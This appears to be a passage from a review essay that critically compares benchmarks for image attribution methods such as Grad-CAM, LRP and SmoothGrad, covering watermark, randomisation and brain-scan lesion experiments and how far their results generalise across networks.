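Zhang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that a method that isn't faithful in a controlled environment can be unreliable in the wild. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that such a method's performance in more complex scenarios is unreliable. The weaker claim follows from the failure, which shows that the method doesn't work everywhere. The stronger claim needs another premise, that a method that fails on a simple network will probably fail on a complicated one.

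This premise is often plausible, but a hand-built network can also be difficult in ways that trained networks are not, and it may lie outside the class of models the method was made for. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the main challenge is to design a model that belongs to the right class. They argue that theirs does because it has conventional layers and a realistic size. That is enough if the class consists of all networks with a certain architecture. But users need a method to work on the networks that training produces, which are a tiny part of that class, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. For example, its colour detector goes from a full response to none when a pixel changes by one brightness level. This causes trouble for plain gradients, but that trouble is little evidence of how they would perform on networks that respond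 gradually.

The cause of a failure is the best guide to whether it carries over to other classifiers. Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of a pattern in the network of logic gates because it gives each grid a single weight for the whole image. It does this in every network, so it should make the same mistake wherever the position of a pattern matters. The cause of DeepSHAP's mixed signs on the colour counter is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found a similar mixture in DeepSHAP's map of a photograph for VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, and treat it as support for their result. But neighbouring pixels may really have opposite effects in VGG16, and nobody can check this without a reference.

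Haufe and colleagues similarly write that benchmarks can invalidate a method through a counterexample but can only partially validate it, because no benchmark covers every real-world configuration. They recommend adding theoretical analysis where possible.

### Sixteen benchmarks without a common winner

If passes carried over well to other classifiers, different benchmarks should favour the same methods. In a February 2026 review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared sixteen image benchmarks that had together tested 32 explanation methods, and found no agreement on the best one.

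The benchmarks define the correct answer in three ways. In twelve, the class depends on whether some element is present, and the reference is that element's location. In three, the makers set the importance of the elements in advance, as a ranking, signs or numbers. The last, FunnyBirds, measures importance by intervention. In the other fifteen, the reference describes the classifier only if something makes the classifier use the elements as the reference specifies, such as Guidotti's handwritten rule or the random labels used by Zhou and colleagues.

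Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also note that some methods never came out best, and suggest that these may be unreliable. Never coming out best is weak evidence of unreliability. If each of the sixteen benchmarks has at most one winner, at least half of the 32 methods will go without a win, however good they are. Thirteen of the methods appeared in only one benchmark, so they had only one chance to win. A method that always came second would also count as never best.

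The disagreement could come from different questions, scores or networks, and any one of these can be enough. On FunnyBirds, a method's score depended heavily on how the reference removed parts, and RISE did much better on a vision transformer than on ResNet-50. On the bird silhouettes, using a different score moved LIME from last place to first.

The review can't show which of the three matters most, because benchmarks that share one design choice often share others. For example, all twelve benchmarks whose reference is a mask use scores for spatial overlap, and the five that work with a user's own photographs all place them in fixed positions with no background. A mosaic benchmark and a benchmark with geometric shapes therefore differ in several ways. Researchers could isolate the effect of the score with little extra work by saving the maps from each benchmark and rescoring them with the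 scores used in the other benchmarks, wherever the references allow it.

### When the planted feature stands out

Benchmarks might also agree only because the relevant feature is conspicuous in all of them. An attribution method that highlights whatever is conspicuous in a picture would look right on every one.

Clark and colleagues designed their watermark experiment to test this. With 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, they trained 25 networks for each of the three conditions (watermark as a shortcut, uninformative watermark, no watermark). They then explained the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using deconvolution, integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. Each possible reason for highlighting the watermark predicts a different result:

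| What drives the attribution | When the watermark should get most importance |
|---|---|
| Information about the label | After training with the watermark as a shortcut |
| Suppression | After either kind of training with watermarks, more than after training without them |
| Novelty | Only after training without watermarks |
| Conspicuousness | Whenever the test picture contains it, whatever the training |

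The results fit the last row best. Across all three training conditions, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the relative importance of the watermarked area, depending on the method. The training condition explained 8% to 31%, mostly because the networks trained without watermarks differed from the other two groups, which hardly differed from each other. An edge filter that doesn't use the network also gave the area more importance when the watermark was present. Placing the watermark at random gave equivalent results.

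In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole pictures. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored their colours as hue, lightness and saturation. For one group of networks, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. These networks had an AUC of 0.97 on new pictures with the same shortcut but 0.64 on pictures where brightness no longer predicted the class, so they relied heavily on brightness. For the other two groups, brightness carried no information about the class.

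With four of the five methods, lightness values received a larger share of the importance in brightened pictures and a smaller share in darkened ones, and this share hardly depended on which group a network belonged to. The fifth method, deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in both kinds of altered picture, but only for the networks that had learned the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends mainly on conspicuousness and that what a network has learned plays a negligible role. The second claim is too strong, because the training condition explained 31% of the variation for deconvolution, and they acknowledge that they can't completely dismiss the effects of information and novelty. Adding a watermark also changes the network's input, so a faithful map may change too.

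The brightness result has a similar problem. Suppose a network's output rises by 0.5 for each unit of lightness. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero then assigns 0.4 to a pixel with lightness 0.8 and 0.1 to one with lightness 0.2. Both values are correct as differences from the baseline, although the network treats the two pixels alike. Both experiments also cover only one kind of small convolutional network, with the methods at their default settings.

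Benchmarks are affected however this question is settled. The watermark covered 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12% of the picture. If its pixels get twice the average importance, 24% of the attribution falls inside it. A benchmark that used the watermark as its planted cue would therefore score a typical method at twice the chance level, but the method would score at least as well on networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions in medical images may inflate scores in this way, and call for planted features that blend into their surroundings.

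However, when Zhou and colleagues made their planted changes more visible, most combinations of method and change showed no consistent improvement. Scoring an edge filter against the same mask, as XAI-TRIS does, is a simple way to find out how much of a good result could come from the image alone.

### Networks with random weights

A method that responded only to the picture would give the same map for every network. The 2018 randomisation check by Adebayo and colleagues, which guided backpropagation failed, relies on this. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that two similar maps can both be right. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, a random network's output may depend on the digit too, so a correct map could highlight the digit for both the trained and the random network. Photographs with a single object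 in the middle may have the same problem.

They describe the problem with a causal diagram. The task T determines which images X the tester uses and what the trained network M learns, and the map S depends on both X and M. The task therefore links M to S by a second route, M ← T → X → S, which can distort the apparent effect of the network on the map. Their correction averages over tasks:

effect of the network on the map of x = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

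Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. The 2018 check used only natural tasks, such as naming the digit. For these tasks, the difference can be close to zero even if the method responds to the network.

Confounding doesn't seem quite the right name for this, because a tester who runs two networks on the same image changes only the network, so the difference between the maps is a real effect of that change. The practical criticism still stands, because the difference varies from task to task and a result for one task may not hold for another.

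Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ:

- They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. Its guided backpropagation maps of whole digits clearly differed from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it had to name.
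- They joined pairs of small photographs, only one of which determined the label. After training to an accuracy of about 77%, the network's maps highlighted only that photograph, while a random network's maps highlighted both.

They judged these maps by eye and gave no scores. The experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to the network, but they don't show that the method is faithful. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to separate methods, since the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass the revised version. Guided backpropagation also has mixed results on benchmarks with references, doing better on CLEVR-XAI than on BAM.

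### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Medical images are a useful test of how far results generalize because they look very different from photographs. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, took brain-scan slices from about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice. The lesions in a slice were either all round or all irregular, and a network had to tell which. They scored explanations against a mask of the lesions, using top-k accuracy.

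They began with two versions of the VGG-16 network, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to tell women's brain scans from men's. They then retrained between one and all five blocks of layers on the lesions. All but the least retrained networks exceeded 90% accuracy. Among networks with similar accuracy, those that had started with brain scans scored better with every attribution method. Scores also ranged from very good to very poor across images.

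This is fairly direct evidence that a pass on one network doesn't guarantee a pass on another, even if both do the same task equally well. It doesn't show whether the explanations were less faithful or the networks depended on different pixels, because the reference describes the data, not the networks. All the lesions in a slice are the same kind, so one is enough to reveal the class. If a slice has four equally large lesions and a network relies on one, a faithful map might score only 25%. Oliveira and colleagues did find that the maps generally missed some lesions.

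The task is also artificial. Doctors would want to tell healthy brains from diseased ones, but Oliveira and colleagues chose to distinguish round from irregular lesions because a reference for "healthy" would be difficult to define. They acknowledge that this distinction has no immediate physiological basis.

The benchmarking platform *EXACT* (2024) includes the dataset, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* uses it to test a new method. In the two slices that paper shows, edge filters miss the lesions because the lesions have no clear edges, although the same filters do well on the sharp shapes of XAI-TRIS. Two slices are little evidence, but they suggest that edge filters can miss a planted lesion. The lesion may still stand out by its brightness.

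Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, ran a more realistic test using about 45,000 unaltered scans from the UK Biobank, a large health database. They chose what the network had to predict so that the information would come from a known place. The volume of a single brain structure is related to the size of the whole brain and to many other structures, so they calculated how much of that volume other brain measurements could predict and trained the network to predict the remainder. When they removed the structure from the scans, the network could no longer do so.

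They also trained networks on labels that combined two such remainders, and on the total amount of real lesions in each scan. Across these tasks, SmoothGrad was consistently accurate, while Grad-CAM often failed to find the right region and LRP highlighted large areas outside it. On ImageNet photographs, however, LRP and Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad did less well.

The check by Siegel and colleagues shows that the target structure is needed, but not that the rest of the brain is irrelevant. It therefore doesn't justify their treating any attribution outside the structure as an error of the method. Suppose a structure measures 8 millilitres in two people, and the volume predicted from the rest of the brain is 7.5 for the first and 8.5 for the second. The remainders are +0.5 and −0.5. A network that used only the structure would have to give both people the same answer, so a better network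 would also measure other parts of the brain and subtract the volume they predict. A faithful map would mark those parts, which are suppressors.

This probably doesn't explain all of LRP's extra marks, because SmoothGrad's maps of the same networks concentrated on the target. The failure may instead come from LRP's settings. Siegel and colleagues point out that gradient × input, which corresponds to the most basic LRP rule, did well. They also point out that some of the usual rules discard negative effects, which may matter more when a network predicts a quantity than when it names an object.

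The reversal on photographs is a strong reason not to choose a method for brain scans based on its ImageNet results. It is weaker evidence about why the methods differ, because the two tests also used different tasks and references.

### Realism against certainty

Each step towards realism in these studies made the correct answer less certain. The same is true of reference classifiers more generally:

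| Classifier | What its makers know | What differs from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rule or weights | The complete rule | The weights, the images and the task |
| Network trained on a planted cue with random labels | Where its information about the label comes from | The cue and the labels |
| Network measured by removing parts | The effects of those removals | The rendered scenes or the extra training |
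| Network trained on unaltered scans | That it needs the target region | The quantity it predicts |
| Ordinary network on ordinary photographs | Nothing certain about which pixels matter | Nothing |

Measuring a network's response to a defined change shows for certain how that change affects it, however realistic the network is, but shows little about other changes. Users can also build a reference classifier that more closely resembles their own. A hospital worried about timestamps could scramble the labels of its own X-rays, add a stamp to one class, and train its usual architecture in its usual way. A method that can't find the stamp has failed on a network much like the one the hospital uses. A pass wouldn't show whether the method can find other kinds of marks.

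The gap is hardest to judge for transformers and large pre-trained models. Zhang and colleagues left transformers to later work, and Siegel and colleagues left them out because they required too much computation. Oliveira and colleagues tested only VGG-16. Of the 32 methods in the review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, two were made specifically for transformers, and each appears in just one of the sixteen benchmarks. FunnyBirds and the *Where's Waldo?* shapes do include vision transformers. But RISE scored very differently on two networks, so results from convolutional networks may not hold for transformers.

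Mosaics and generated features can test a pre-trained classifier as it is. Most of the other designs need a network trained for the purpose, which takes more compute as models grow. Fine-tuning a large model on a planted cue takes less compute than training one from scratch, but what the model learned earlier may affect the maps, as it did with the two versions of VGG-16.
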